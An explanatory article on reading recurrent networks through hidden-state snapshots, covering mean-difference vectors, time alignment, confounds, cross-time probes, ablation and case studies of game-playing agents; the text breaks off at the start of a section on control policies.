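# Reading recurrent networks from hidden-state snapshots: comparing conditions at fixed time-steps

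## Recurrent states and how they are compared

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers from each time-step to the next as its internal record of the past. Engineers have trained such networks to recognise speech and handwriting, to model language and to steer agents that see only part of their surroundings. Neuroscientists use them as models of working memory. Training sets the weights that update this vector, but nobody assigns meanings to its entries, so finding out what a trained network has stored there requires an experiment.

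One of the simplest such experiments compares snapshots. A researcher runs the network through many episodes (an episode is one complete run of a task, such as a game, a trial or a sentence) and records the hidden-state vector at one chosen time-step in each. The researcher then sorts the episodes into conditions, for example "reward on the left" and "reward on the right", and looks for the dimensions on which the two sets of snapshots differ. The calculation involves little more than subtracting averages. It is harder to choose the time-step, account for whatever else differs between the conditions, and show that the network uses the difference in its state.

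The method is more than thirty years old. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a network to predict the next word, froze its weights, saved its hidden vector after every word and averaged the vectors for each word. A year later, he plotted the vectors for matched singular and plural sentences as paths through the network's state space. Neuroscientists use much the same method on recordings from animals performing trials, as *Beyond the brain-computer interface* (Loriette, Amengual and Ben Hamed, 2022) describes.

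### The recurrent update

Every recurrent network has an update of the form

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

Here x(t) is the input at time-step t, h(t) is the hidden state, and F is a function that stays the same at every step once training has ended. In the simplest networks F multiplies the old state and the new input by two weight matrices, adds the results and squashes each entry into the range from −1 to 1:

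h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

A unit is one entry of h as the network stores it. The network computes its output, such as the next word or action, from h(t). Information from before time t can reach h(t) only through h(t−1).

Elman compared this arrangement to a combination lock. Each number dialled moves the lock into a new state, and its effect depends on the numbers before it. Once the lock is open, only the state the numbers led to remains. He concluded that such a network has no representation of a word in isolation, because the state after a word always reflects both the word and the prior state. This dependence on context is both the main difficulty and the main opportunity in comparing snapshots.

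Plain recurrent networks have difficulty holding information over many steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell state c, and three gates that control what enters the cell state, what stays in it and what it outputs. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each unit. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) give the standard equations in *LSTM*. The table leaves out the "peephole" connections from the cell to the gates, as do some studies.

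| Quantity | Formula | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate | i(t) = σ(W_i x(t) + R_i h(t−1) + b_i) | How much new content enters the cell |
| Forget gate | f(t) = σ(W_f x(t) + R_f h(t−1) + b_f) | How much of the old cell state stays |
| Output gate | o(t) = σ(W_o x(t) + R_o h(t−1) + b_o) | How much of the cell state shows in h |
| Candidate | z(t) = tanh(W_z x(t) + R_z h(t−1) + b_z) | The new content on offer |
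| Cell state | c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ z(t) | The longer-lasting memory |
| Hidden state | h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t)) | What the output and the next step's gates read |

The function σ squashes a number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors unit by unit. The final tanh gives the cell's output the same range as an ordinary tanh unit, according to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015). The original LSTM had no forget gate, and later work added one so that the network could reset its state. In 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, Greff and colleagues found that the forget gate and the tanh on the cell's output were the most critical parts of the design.

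For example, a unit's cell might hold 0.3 from earlier steps. When an input worth storing arrives, the forget gate is 0, the input gate is 1 and the candidate is 0.9, so the cell now holds 0.9. For the next ten steps the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the cell stays at 0.9 whatever the inputs are. (With a forget gate of 0.9, it would have decayed to 0.31.) When the output gate is 1, h becomes tanh(0.9), about 0.72. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, work out the same schedule for a unit that has to hold the grammatical number of a subject until the verb.

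If the output gate had stayed at 0 during those ten steps, h would have been 0 throughout, and a researcher who recorded only h would have missed the memory still intact in c. The complete state of an LSTM therefore includes both h and c for every layer. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative, merges the input and forget gates and carries a single vector.

### The comparison, step by step

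An agent sees a light on its left or right, walks ten steps down a bare corridor, and earns a reward if it then turns towards the side where the light was. Does its hidden state encode that side during the walk, and if so, on which dimensions?

A researcher comparing hidden states must first choose when to compare them. The moment can be set by the clock (time-step 6 of every episode) or by an event (the last step before the turn), and the two agree only while every episode runs at the same pace. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained small networks to read eight symbols and an instruction, write the symbols out two, three or four times, and then emit an end marker. If a three-copy run and a four-copy run are compared by the clock, when each has finished one copy, the first has two copies left and the second has three, and their states differ. If the runs are instead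 aligned by the number of copies left, the three-copy run has finished one copy and the four-copy run has finished two. Across five tanh networks, the average distance between states aligned this way was 0.165 of the distance between states one copy apart, though it was 0.862 at the worst count and position. Subtracting the states thus gives a substantial vector under the first alignment and a small one under the second. Both results are correct, because the state carries how much remains to be written and has largely dropped the original instruction.

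Hidden states may also carry a piece of information for only part of a sequence. Elman recorded the hidden state after every word of "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". The two paths stayed apart through the relative clause until the main verb, then converged, because nothing later in the sentence depended on the number of the subject. A snapshot one word too late would have shown almost no difference. The right moment is even harder to identify in brains. Loriette and colleagues point out that experimenters can precisely time a movement or the onset of a stimulus, but can only approximate the onset of a covert event, such as a shift of attention, from the cue that preceded it. The designer of an artificial agent has a full log of its inputs and actions, but the step at which the agent "settles on" a side is just as covert.

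Next, the conditions have to match in everything except the variable under study. With an artificial network, unlike an animal, the researcher can run the same episode twice and change one thing. Dräger's paired runs shared their eight symbols, so their states were identical until the instruction arrived, and any later difference came from the instruction. Where exact pairs are impossible, the researcher balances other features across the conditions or varies them at random.

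Learning must be off during recording, or the network changes between the first episode and the last. The log must show whether each snapshot precedes or follows the update for the current input, because an error of one step can turn a measurement of memory into a measurement of the input. It must also show which snapshots come from the same episode.

Then comes the subtraction. With n_A episodes in condition A and n_B in condition B, and with m_A(t) and m_B(t) for the average snapshots at time t, the mean-difference vector is

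d(t) = m_A(t) − m_B(t)

Its raw entries are hard to compare, since units differ in how much they vary anyway. A difference of 0.5 on a unit whose standard deviation is 1 amounts to less than a difference of 0.02 on a unit whose standard deviation is 0.005. So the researcher divides each entry by that unit's spread within the conditions:

standardised difference of unit i = d_i(t) / s_i(t)

s_i(t)² = [(n_A − 1) v_A,i + (n_B − 1) v_B,i] / (n_A + n_B − 2)

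where v_A,i and v_B,i are the variances of unit i at time t inside each condition. In the example just given the two units score 0.5 and 4. The standardised difference measures size, which is separate from statistical significance. With 100 episodes per condition, a standardised difference of about 0.28 passes the usual 5% test; with 1,000 per condition, 0.09 is enough. Anyone willing to run more episodes can make a trivial difference significant.

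The finding must then hold on episodes that were not used to produce it. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a variable from recorded states. The simplest probe projects each new snapshot onto the mean-difference vector and assigns it to the condition whose average is nearer along that line. Loriette and colleagues describe the standard safeguards. The researcher trains the probe on one part of the data, tunes its settings on another and measures its accuracy on a third, or rotates these roles in cross-validation. All snapshots from an episode must stay in the same part, because neighbouring snapshots are so similar that training on some and testing on others would overstate the probe's accuracy.

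The last step is to change the state and watch the behaviour. Up to that point all the evidence concerns what the state contains.

### Confounds and false positives

In the corridor, three things besides memory can separate the snapshots from "left" and "right" episodes.

If the light is still on when the snapshot is taken, the hidden states will differ between the conditions even in an untrained network with random weights, because h(t) depends directly on x(t). A test of memory therefore needs a snapshot from a step where the current input is the same in both conditions, preferably after several steps of identical input.

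If the agent has already started to drift left in "left" episodes, the difference between the snapshots may reflect the movement or the resulting change in view. One remedy is to record before the actions diverge. Another is to design a task in which the variable can change while the action stays the same, like the one Miconi (2017) used in *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics*. His networks received two stimuli in succession, each either A or B, and had to indicate whether they differed. AA and BB episodes require the same response but begin with different stimuli, so a researcher can compare first stimuli while holding the response fixed. Miconi found that the states were separated by stimulus early in the trial, but by the end, states with the same response had largely merged.

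The episodes may also have run for different lengths of time. Many recurrent states drift or cycle as steps go by, whatever the task. If agents reach the end of the corridor at step 12 in "left" episodes and step 15 in "right" ones, a comparison at the turn includes three steps of drift. Comparing at a fixed time-step removes that drift, but the agents are then in different places. Dräger's runs show that neither alignment is right for every question.

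Averaging can also create structure that the network did not learn. When Elman (1990) clustered the average hidden state for each word, the words separated into nouns and verbs, and into animate and inanimate, which suggested that the network had discovered grammar. In a footnote, he relayed Tony Plate's warning that hidden states depend heavily on the preceding inputs. Words of one class tend to follow the same words, so their average states would resemble each other even in a network that had learned nothing. To check for this, Elman suggested clustering the individual occurrences instead of the averages. Another check is to run the whole analysis on an untrained network of the same shape.

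Units can also appear to differ between conditions by chance. A state vector with 256 units gives 256 tests, and if the condition affected no units, testing at the 5% level would still flag about 13 on average (256 × 0.05 = 12.8). A list of 13 "left–right units" is therefore what we would expect if there were no effect. To guard against this, the researcher can use a stricter level for each unit (0.05/256, or about 0.0002), or shuffle the condition labels many times and keep only differences larger than the largest that shuffling produces. The researcher can also select units on one half of the episodes and test them on the other half, where fewer than one of the 13 should pass again by chance.

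Scanning over time multiplies the number of tests. Oliva, Changoluisa and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Recurrent Neural Networks for Enhancing P300-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, trained a network with 50 hidden units to tell from scalp recordings whether the image a person had just been shown was the one they were looking for. For one participant and session, they plotted the absolute difference between each unit's average activation for target and non-target images at each of 32 time-steps. That makes 1,600 differences, of which about 80 would pass a 5% test by chance if none were real. Absolute values also never cancel, so noise alone gives a curve above zero. The largest differences came at the final step, when the network classifies the image, with smaller rises between 250 and 375 milliseconds and between 500 and 687.5 milliseconds.

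A check on other data lends some weight to the earlier rises. When Oliva and colleagues added a layer that combined the network's outputs from all 32 steps, balanced accuracy on held-out sessions rose from 0.71 to 0.80, averaged over eight participants. The earlier steps therefore carried usable information that the final output had partly lost, though it is less certain what that information was. Each recording window lasted a second, but a new image appeared every 400 milliseconds, so the last 600 milliseconds of a window overlapped with the next window. Oliva and colleagues acknowledge that the weight their added layer placed on the steps after 750 milliseconds might reflect the response to the following image. If so, the problem of still-visible input applies here too, in a less obvious form.

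### Why the information has to be in the state

There is good reason to expect the method to find something. If two episodes have the same complete state at time-step t, the update F keeps their states and outputs the same for as long as their inputs are the same. (If the network chooses actions at random, the random draws must also match.) So if something before t makes the network behave differently after t, even though the later inputs are the same, the complete states at t must differ.

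In Dräger's task, the network's input is zero at every step after it has read its instruction, so the state alone must determine when the end marker appears. During copying, the end marker scores below some other symbol, and the current output doesn't indicate whether a run will stop after 16 symbols or 32. The states of two such runs already differ many steps before their outputs do.

Information that the network uses must be in the state, but the state may also hold plenty that the network never uses. Elman noticed that his network distinguished two successive relative clauses although its prediction task did not require it to. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained similar networks on strings from a small artificial grammar and found that the hidden patterns encoded prediction-relevant information about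 the entire path so far. In their later work, by Elman's account, the patterns also encoded details of the path that made no difference to the task. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports similar extra information in 60 LSTM and GRU networks, whose hidden states contained the sufficient statistic (the summary of the past that prediction requires) inside a strictly larger subspace. A successful probe may therefore have decoded information that the network does not use.

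The argument also does not show that a particular recording contains the information. A researcher who saves h but not c, or one layer out of three, has only part of the state, and the memory may be in the rest. Memory can also be outside the network. An agent that moves to the left wall when it sees the left light, and then follows that wall to the end, does not need to store the light's side internally, because its position records the side and its inputs indicate that position at every step. This is consistent with the argument, which assumed identical later inputs. To test whether the agent stores the side internally, a researcher can put it back in the middle of the corridor and see whether it still turns the correct way. Text-generating networks can similarly keep information in their output, since each word they produce becomes the next input.

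Even when the complete state is available, a mean difference of zero does not prove that the state lacks information about the condition. If two units always have the same sign in condition A and always opposite signs in condition B, each can average zero in both conditions, yet together they identify the condition without error. Too few episodes or large variation within each condition can also hide a real difference in means.

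### A memory that rotates

Averaging over time can hide a difference as well, and two units are enough to show how. Episodes in condition A start with the state (1, 0) and episodes in condition B with (−1, 0). There is no further input, and at every step the update turns the state by 30 degrees anticlockwise:

h₁(t) = cos 30° · h₁(t−1) − sin 30° · h₂(t−1)

h₂(t) = sin 30° · h₁(t−1) + cos 30° · h₂(t−1)

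The two states lie opposite each other at every step, so the hidden state always distinguishes the two conditions. But the mean-difference vector rotates with the states. The last column of the table gives the accuracy, at each step, of a probe trained at step 0, which amounts to the rule "condition A if the first unit is positive".

| Step | State in condition A | State in condition B | Mean difference | Accuracy of the step-0 probe |
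|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) | 100% |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) | (1, 1.73) | 100% |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 2) | 50% |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, −0.87) | (−1, 1.73) | 0% |
| 6 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0% |
| 9 | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −2) | 50% |
| 12 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) | 100% |

The difference has length 2 at every step, but its average over a full turn of 12 steps is (0, 0), so a researcher who pooled snapshots from the whole period would report that the network had stored nothing. A researcher who looked at only one step would identify the first unit as the memory unit at step 0 but the second unit at step 3. One who compared step 0 with step 6, where the difference points in the opposite direction, might conclude that the stored information had changed.

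The remedy is to train a probe on snapshots from one time-step and test it on snapshots from another, for every pair of time-steps. This cross-time test produces a square grid of accuracies. High accuracy along the diagonal, where the training and test times are the same, means that the information is present at each time-step. High accuracy everywhere means that the same directions carry the information throughout, as they do when the memory rests at a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. High accuracy only on the diagonal indicates a dynamic code, in which different directions carry the same information at different times.

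Miconi ran this test on his trained networks of 200 units. Probes could read the identity of the first stimulus while it was showing, during the delay, and while the second stimulus was showing. But a probe trained on the period of the first stimulus (0 to 200 milliseconds) and applied to the period of the second (400 to 600 milliseconds) scored about 50%, which is chance, and in places below chance. A score below chance means the information is there with its sign reversed, as at steps 4 and 6 in the table. Researchers have also seen dynamic codes in brain recordings.

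Rotation also occurs in trained networks. Dräger trained linear state-space models, recurrent networks without squashing, in which the 128 units form 64 pairs and each update rotates and rescales the state within each pair. The difference between runs with different copy counts rotated in each of these 64 planes. While the network was copying, the planes' contributions to the end marker's score had mixed signs and cancelled. Near the correct stopping step, most of the contributions had the same sign, and the end marker received the highest score. Dräger then rotated the difference in each plane by a separate angle, without changing its length. The networks still copied between 99.9% and 100% of the symbols correctly, but they stopped at the intended step in only 1.5% to 4.7% of sequences. The stopping time depended on the angles of the planes relative to one another, which a researcher tracking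 only the size of the difference would have missed.

### Units and directions

In the rotating example it made little sense to ask *which unit* held the memory. For a purely linear recurrence this holds in general. Write the update and the output as

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t), y(t) = C h(t)

and choose any invertible matrix P. Define new coordinates k(t) = P h(t). Then

k(t) = (P A P⁻¹) k(t−1) + (P B) x(t), y(t) = (C P⁻¹) k(t)

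This is another linear network with different weights and units, but it gives exactly the same output for every input, so no behavioural experiment could favour one description over the other. If P turns the axes of the two-unit example by 45 degrees, the mean difference at step 0 becomes (1.41, −1.41), and a memory that seemed to occupy one unit now occupies two. The change of coordinates preserves the accuracy of a linear probe and, once re-expressed in the new coordinates, the direction (a weighted combination of units) that separates the conditions. In Dräger's linear models, it also preserves the planes of rotation, but the two axes within each plane are arbitrary.

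Squashing functions and gates remove most of this freedom. The function tanh acts on each unit separately, so mixing the units before squashing gives a different result from mixing them afterwards, except for trivial changes such as renumbering the units or flipping their signs. In an LSTM, every cell has its own forget gate, so one unit can keep its content for fifty steps while another loses its content in two. The update now depends on the choice of axes, which makes it reasonable to look for single units that store single variables.

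Dräger's tanh networks supply some evidence that the axes matter. The difference between two runs obeys an exact rule there: at each step the weight matrix mixes it, and then tanh shrinks each unit's share by a factor of its own, between 0 and 1. Dräger recomputed the difference with altered factors and checked how often the resulting states still decoded to the network's own output. With the average factors from other sequences at the same step, the output agreed in 85.9% of cases. With the factors shuffled among the units, it agreed in 1.0%. (He decoded these states without feeding them back into the network, so the figures concern how the difference travels and not what the network would have done.)

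Still, the axes are only partly fixed. The weight matrix mixes all the units at every step, and nothing in training generally forces a variable of interest onto one axis. Elman wrote in 1991 that the dimensions of interest are not guaranteed to line up with hidden units, which is what it means for a representation to be distributed. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the recorded states vary most, and could read whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural from the second component of a 70-unit network. The depth of nested clauses showed in a plot of the first and eleventh components, so a direction that matters to the task need not be among those with the most variation. The mean-difference vector has an advantage here because it uses the condition labels. It gives a direction in the full space, and its entries show whether that direction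 lies along one unit, several or all of them.

### Changing the state

Researchers can use ablation or intervention to test whether a network uses what they found by comparing its states. In an ablation, they remove the contribution of a unit or group of units, usually by setting it to zero, and measure the change in behaviour. Lakretz and colleagues did this to every unit of a language model, one at a time. In an intervention, researchers change a recorded state to a chosen value, or replace it with one from another episode, and let the network continue running. Ablation can show that behaviour depends on a unit, while an intervention can also test a specific prediction, such as that the agent should turn right instead of left after the change.

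Ablation can also mislead. In the rotating example, setting the first unit to zero at step 0 sends both conditions to (0, 0) and permanently erases the memory, but the same ablation at step 3 changes nothing because the unit is already at zero. If several units carry the same information, removing any one of them may do no harm. If the unit is never zero in normal operation, the damage could come from putting the network in an unusual state rather than from removing the variable. Setting the unit to its average is less disruptive.

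Dräger's experiment on the tanh networks is a useful model for interventions, above all for its controls. He used one set of sequences to learn a transformation from a state with a given number of copies left to the corresponding state with one copy fewer. He then applied it to new sequences at the boundary between two copies, leaving the network otherwise untouched. In 94.4% of cases, the network wrote the right symbols and emitted the end marker exactly one copy early. Adding only the average change, a mean-difference vector for adjacent counts, achieved this in 72.8% of cases. The difference of means was therefore enough to change the count in many cases, but the rest of the effect needed a correction that depended on the particular state.

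Dräger ran two controls. One learned the transformation from shuffled pairs of states, and the other replaced the current state with the average target state. Neither produced any fully correct outputs. Both still got the stopping time right in about half the sequences (45.6% and 52.0%), but symbol accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing among sixteen symbols. If he had scored only the stopping time, a control that destroyed the network's memory of the sequence would have appeared to work about half the time.

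The linear models needed a different control. Starting from runs of three copies, Dräger shifted the first output state along one fixed direction, in proportion to the desired change in count, to produce one, two, four or five copies. With a fitted direction, 91.1% to 97.6% of sequences stopped at the intended time, depending on the model. With the mean difference between count instructions as the direction, 54.8% to 72.4% did, and with a random direction of the same length, at most 0.1% did.

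## Single dimensions in two game-playing agents

Researchers have often tried to read single units in game-playing agents. In *DRLViz*, Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) asked experts to interpret the memory of an agent that collects items in a video game. In *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Spranger (2021) sorted the units of another agent into two groups and named each group after what they thought it stored. Later researchers have asked for stronger evidence than either study offered, but both papers give enough detail to work out which comparisons were missing.

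### The Harlow task and the restoring gate

The psychologist Harry Harlow offered monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which had food under it. The objects swapped places at random, but the food stayed with the same object for six trials, and then two new objects replaced them. After long practice, the monkeys needed only one trial with a new pair to learn which object to choose, according to BKHMSI's *Meta-RL*, an earlier code repository by AlKhamissi.

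AlKhamissi and colleagues reduced this task to one dimension. Their agent stands in a ring of 16 cells, sees eight at a time, and can only move its view one cell left or right. Each trial begins with a cross. The agent receives a reward of 0.2 for bringing the cross to the centre of its view, which is called fixation. The cross then disappears and two objects appear, one on either side. Centring the correct object gives a reward of 1, and centring the other gives −1. An episode has six trials and lasts at most 120 time-steps.

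The same two objects, with the same one rewarded, can return in a later episode. An agent that remembered the earlier episode could choose correctly on the first trial, where it would otherwise have to guess. An ordinary LSTM cannot do this, because it starts every episode with a fresh cell state. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, had already proposed a remedy. At the end of each episode their agent saves its cell state in an external store, filed under a context vector that identifies the task. When the context recurs, the agent retrieves the saved state and adds it to the current one through an extra gate, r. In the version that AlKhamissi and colleagues used, with m(t) for the retrieved state, the update is

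c(t) = i(t) ⊙ z(t) + f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + r(t) ⊙ tanh(m(t))

The first two terms are the ordinary LSTM update, and r(t) has the same form as the other gates, with its own weights. If the task is new, m(t) is zero. Ritter and colleagues reasoned that a saved cell state can go straight back into the cell because the rest of the network still uses its units the same way. When they supplied the retrieved state as extra input instead, performance dropped to chance. With the gate in place and the weights frozen, their agent chose better each time a context returned, so the improvement had to come from the stored states.

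The agent in the Harlow task retrieves its memory when it first sees the two objects, just after the first fixation of the episode. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore recorded at that event, whatever the time-step. If they had recorded at the fourth step of every episode, for example, some snapshots would have been taken while the agent was looking at the objects and others while it was still turning towards the cross.

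Recording at an event also has drawbacks. The agent's behaviour determines when the event happens, so anything that slows the agent down delays the snapshot, and an episode in which it never fixates produces none. Here the objects also appear at the same moment as the memory returns, so a cell state recorded then reflects both the new input and the memory.

### Two groups of units

AlKhamissi and colleagues trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, each with 256 LSTM units, for 25,000 episodes. They kept the 30 that earned the most reward and tested each for 1,000 episodes with objects not used in training. As training went on, each unit's gate value at fixation settled until it varied little between episodes. They defined r* for each unit as the largest value its gate reached at fixation in the last 1,000 training episodes. About 25% of units had an r* of 0.9 or more, and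 about 30% had an r* below 0.1.

They called units with high values "episodic" neurons, which carry information about a particular task, and units with low values "abstract" neurons, which encode knowledge common to all the tasks. Two other results supported these names.

The first came from comparing the cell state at the first fixation with the cell state at every other step, separately for units in different ranges of r*. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the result to suggest that certain units hold the identity of the winning object and so change less during an episode. But a unit that held 0.8 in every episode of every task would also be perfectly stable, without identifying any object. It would be more useful to test whether a unit's value is more alike in two episodes of the same task than in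 two episodes of different tasks.

The masking tests were more informative. For a series of r* thresholds, AlKhamissi and colleagues set to zero either all the units at or above the threshold or all those below it. Removing the units with r* of 0.9 or more cut performance on the first trial of recurring tasks by 30%. As they lowered the threshold to remove more units, the time the agent took to fixate hardly changed until nearly every unit was gone. Removing units from the lowest r* upwards made the agent slower to fixate, and its first-trial performance declined gradually.

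### What a gate value measures

A gate value indicates how much of a stored number the network would restore. It does not indicate what the number is, or whether it differs between tasks. The Harlow task allows an unusually clean way of separating these, though AlKhamissi and colleagues report no such comparison. Suppose the agent meets the same two objects in the same positions in two episodes. In task A the left-hand object is the winner and in task B the right-hand one is, and the agent has met both tasks before. If it has made the same moves so far, its input and its previous state are identical in the two episodes, and so are all its gates. Only the retrieved memory differs. Subtracting one cell state from the other then leaves

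c_A(t) − c_B(t) = r(t) ⊙ [tanh(m_A) − tanh(m_B)]

The two factors in this difference are the gate and the stored contents. Three invented units show how much they can differ.

| Unit | Gate | Stored value in task A | Stored value in task B | Restored in A | Restored in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 2 | −2 | 0.92 | −0.92 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
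| 3 | 0.05 | 2 | −2 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

A closed gate is weak evidence that a unit holds knowledge common to all tasks, because the unit might just as well hold something about the current episode that the agent works out afresh each time. Judged by their gates, units 1 and 2 are episodic and unit 3 is abstract. But unit 2 is the same in both tasks, and unit 3 recorded the winner at the end of the earlier episode as clearly as unit 1 did, although the network restores very little of unit 3's record.

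Taking the maximum biases the results toward open gates. A gate that was at 0.2 in 999 episodes and at 0.95 in one would count as open. The low group is more reliable, since a unit with r* below 0.1 stayed below 0.1 in all thousand episodes. The gates' stability late in training makes large errors less likely, but reporting the average and spread would have addressed the problem directly.

Keeping the best 30 networks is reasonable if the aim is to learn how successful agents manage the task, but it gives weaker evidence of how regularly the two groups emerge. An agent earns more by choosing correctly on the first trial, so selecting on reward favours networks that learned to use their memory.

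The masked groups also differ in size. In a network of 256 units, about a quarter have r* of 0.9 or more, so at that threshold the "episodic" test removes about 64 units and the "abstract" test removes about 192. Comparing the top 64 with the roughly 77 units below 0.1 would be fairer. That comparison probably still favours the paper's interpretation, since first-trial performance declined only gradually as units with low r* were removed. But the paper reports no control with random groups of equal size, like the one discussed below for a Sokoban-playing network. If removing 64 random units had lowered performance by 25%, the choice of units would account for only a small part of the 30% drop.

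The steady time to fixation partly makes up for this, because it shows that removing the high-gate units did not disable the agent altogether. But fixation is the less demanding test, because the cross is in view when the episode begins and the agent can turn towards it without remembering anything.

An intervention could settle most of these doubts. When the agent meets a familiar pair, a researcher could take the memory from the task with the rewards reversed, restore it only in the high-gate units, and check whether the agent then picks the losing object.

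Ritter and colleagues had been more cautious about their own gates. In their task, some episodes came with a cue to an earlier episode whose reward might be repeated. The average gate value across units was 0.365 in cued episodes where the agent acted correctly and 0.358 in those where it did not. The difference was highly significant (p < 10⁻²⁰), but they pointed out that it was very small and that other processes might be at work. This average also hides how the units differ. A mean of 0.36 could come from every gate being about a third open, or from about a third of the gates being fully open and the rest shut. The unit-by-unit histogram in the later study was an improvement in this respect.

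### The armour dimension

DRLViz is a visual interface for inspecting an agent's memory. Jaunet and colleagues tried it on an agent playing a scenario in the video game Doom, where it had to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order. Touching an item out of order ended the episode. The agent saw only what was in front of it and had a 128-unit GRU state, which the interface displays as a heat map with a row for each unit and a column for each time-step. Negative values are blue, positive values are orange, and values near zero are grey. Three experts each spent 35 minutes exploring recordings from a set of 20 episodes.

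One of them selected the opening stretch of an episode, sorted the units by how little they changed during it, and noticed a row that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange afterwards. He thought the unit encoded whether the agent had seen the green armour. In a second episode, the same unit started out grey. He replayed both episodes and found that the agent had started the first facing the red armour and the second with no armour in view. In a third episode, the green armour was visible from the start and the unit was orange throughout. He concluded that the unit encoded whether the agent had seen *an* armour. He then noticed that it stayed orange after the agent had picked up the green armour, even with the red armour in view, and added that it also encoded having picked up the green armour.

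Sorting the episodes by what the agent had seen would have made the disagreement between these readings plain.

| Reading | No armour seen yet | Only the red seen | Green seen, now out of view, not picked up | Green picked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has seen the green armour | no | no | yes | yes |
| Has seen an armour | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Green armour is in view or picked up | no | no | no | yes |
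| Colour reported | grey | blue | none reported | orange |

One description fits all the colours in the last row. The unit is near zero before the agent has seen any armour, negative when it has seen only the red, and positive once it has seen the green. If this is right, the expert's first reading was nearly correct, and the second seemed necessary only because he counted both blue and orange as "active". But this description was also fitted to a handful of episodes after the fact, so, like his, it needs to be tested.

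The third column is decisive because the green armour is no longer on the screen. Ordinary episodes may rarely supply the missing case, since the agent has good reason to head for the green armour once it sees it. In a simulator, the researcher can create this case by removing the armour after the agent glimpses it, or by turning the agent round. The researcher should take the snapshot a fixed number of steps after the armour leaves view, with the same scene in front of the agent in every condition. A fixed time-step in the episode would not work, because the agent has usually seen and collected more by later steps.

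Another expert found two units that were blue while the agent searched for the last item, and he interpreted them as recording that it had picked up the health pack. He also noticed that they became active four steps before the pick-up. The agent did not have the pack yet, so the units must have reflected something else at that point, perhaps its approach to the pack. Aligning many episodes at the pick-up would show whether the units regularly changed early.

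Nobody removed the armour unit to see whether the agent then collected items in the wrong order. Jaunet and colleagues did try a broader ablation on a different scenario and an agent with 512 units, keeping the most active half and zeroing the rest. Averaged over 100 episodes, the agent survived 494 steps instead of 504 and collected 37.9 health packs instead of 37.6. It is interesting that the agent could do without half of its memory, but less surprising given that the zeroed units were the least active. They called the experts' readings hints for hypotheses to be studied outside the tool, for example with statistics. They also planned to add alignment by events such as picking up an item.

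### Later work on agents' memory

Some of the strongest reasons for caution came from AlKhamissi's own later work. In *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions* (2021), AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues trained an agent with an LSTM and an episodic memory on a game in which it has to discover what differently coloured potions do to stones. When they kept the memory empty, the agent's average score fell from 273 to 169, not far above the 146 of a random heuristic. They then trained a second agent that had to choose individual potions instead of colours. It saved its experiences in the same format as the first but made no use of them, scoring 156 with its memory and 157 without.

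That study also reported single units that encode abstract task variables, as neurons in animals do. A few months later, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues, including Ritter, trained a similar agent on a rule-based task that neuroscientists use with monkeys (*Epiphenomenal representations of abstract rules in a connectionist model*, 2022). Units that represented the rule emerged in the recurrent network, but ablating them had minimal impact on performance, while ablating other units could degrade it severely. Someone who found the rule units and then saw performance collapse after damaging the whole network would have wrongly concluded that the agent relied on those units. Ablating a group of 64 units chosen by a gate threshold could lead to the same mistake, since the group may contain some units that represent the winning object and others whose removal impairs performance.

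More recent studies tend to test the carried state as a whole before interpreting any part of it. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), one variant of an agent with recurrent memory got steadily worse at a maze as it repeated it, until it did worse than an agent with no memory. Wiping the variant's memory before each attempt removed the decline. The carried state therefore caused the decline, though the paper notes that this doesn't show which property of the state was responsible.

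*μVLA* (2026) adds a small set of memory vectors to a large pretrained robot-control model and prevents them from reading the model's action outputs. This rules out one confound in snapshot comparisons, that the "memory" merely copies the planned action. On five tasks that require remembering or anticipating, the best version succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 48% for the same model without memory, trained on episodes in the same order. A model that received the first frame again at every step reached 85%. The memory evidently provided much of the benefit of seeing the first frame again, whatever form the information took inside it.

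*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) uses a more quantitative version of the alignment by event planned in *DRLViz*. It studies an agent that flies a drone and sometimes has control taken from it for a while. The study uses linear probes to decode the drone's own motion, the position of its destination and the distance to other aircraft from the agent's LSTM state, in windows timed from the moment the agent regains control. One window runs from 15 to 60 steps after that moment, to show whether any loss of information lasts. The probes are trained on 250 uninterrupted runs and tested on 250 others. If a probe does poorly after an interruption, the state may have lost the information or may encode it differently, so the study also fits a separate probe to the interrupted runs.

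## Physical parameters and task solutions in control policies

In a simulator, a researcher can set physical parameters, such as an object's size and mass, for each episode. The network that controls the robot isn't given these values, so to handle the object well it has to infer them from how the object moves. The researcher can then check whether the network's recurrent state differs between large and small objects, and how soon the difference appears.

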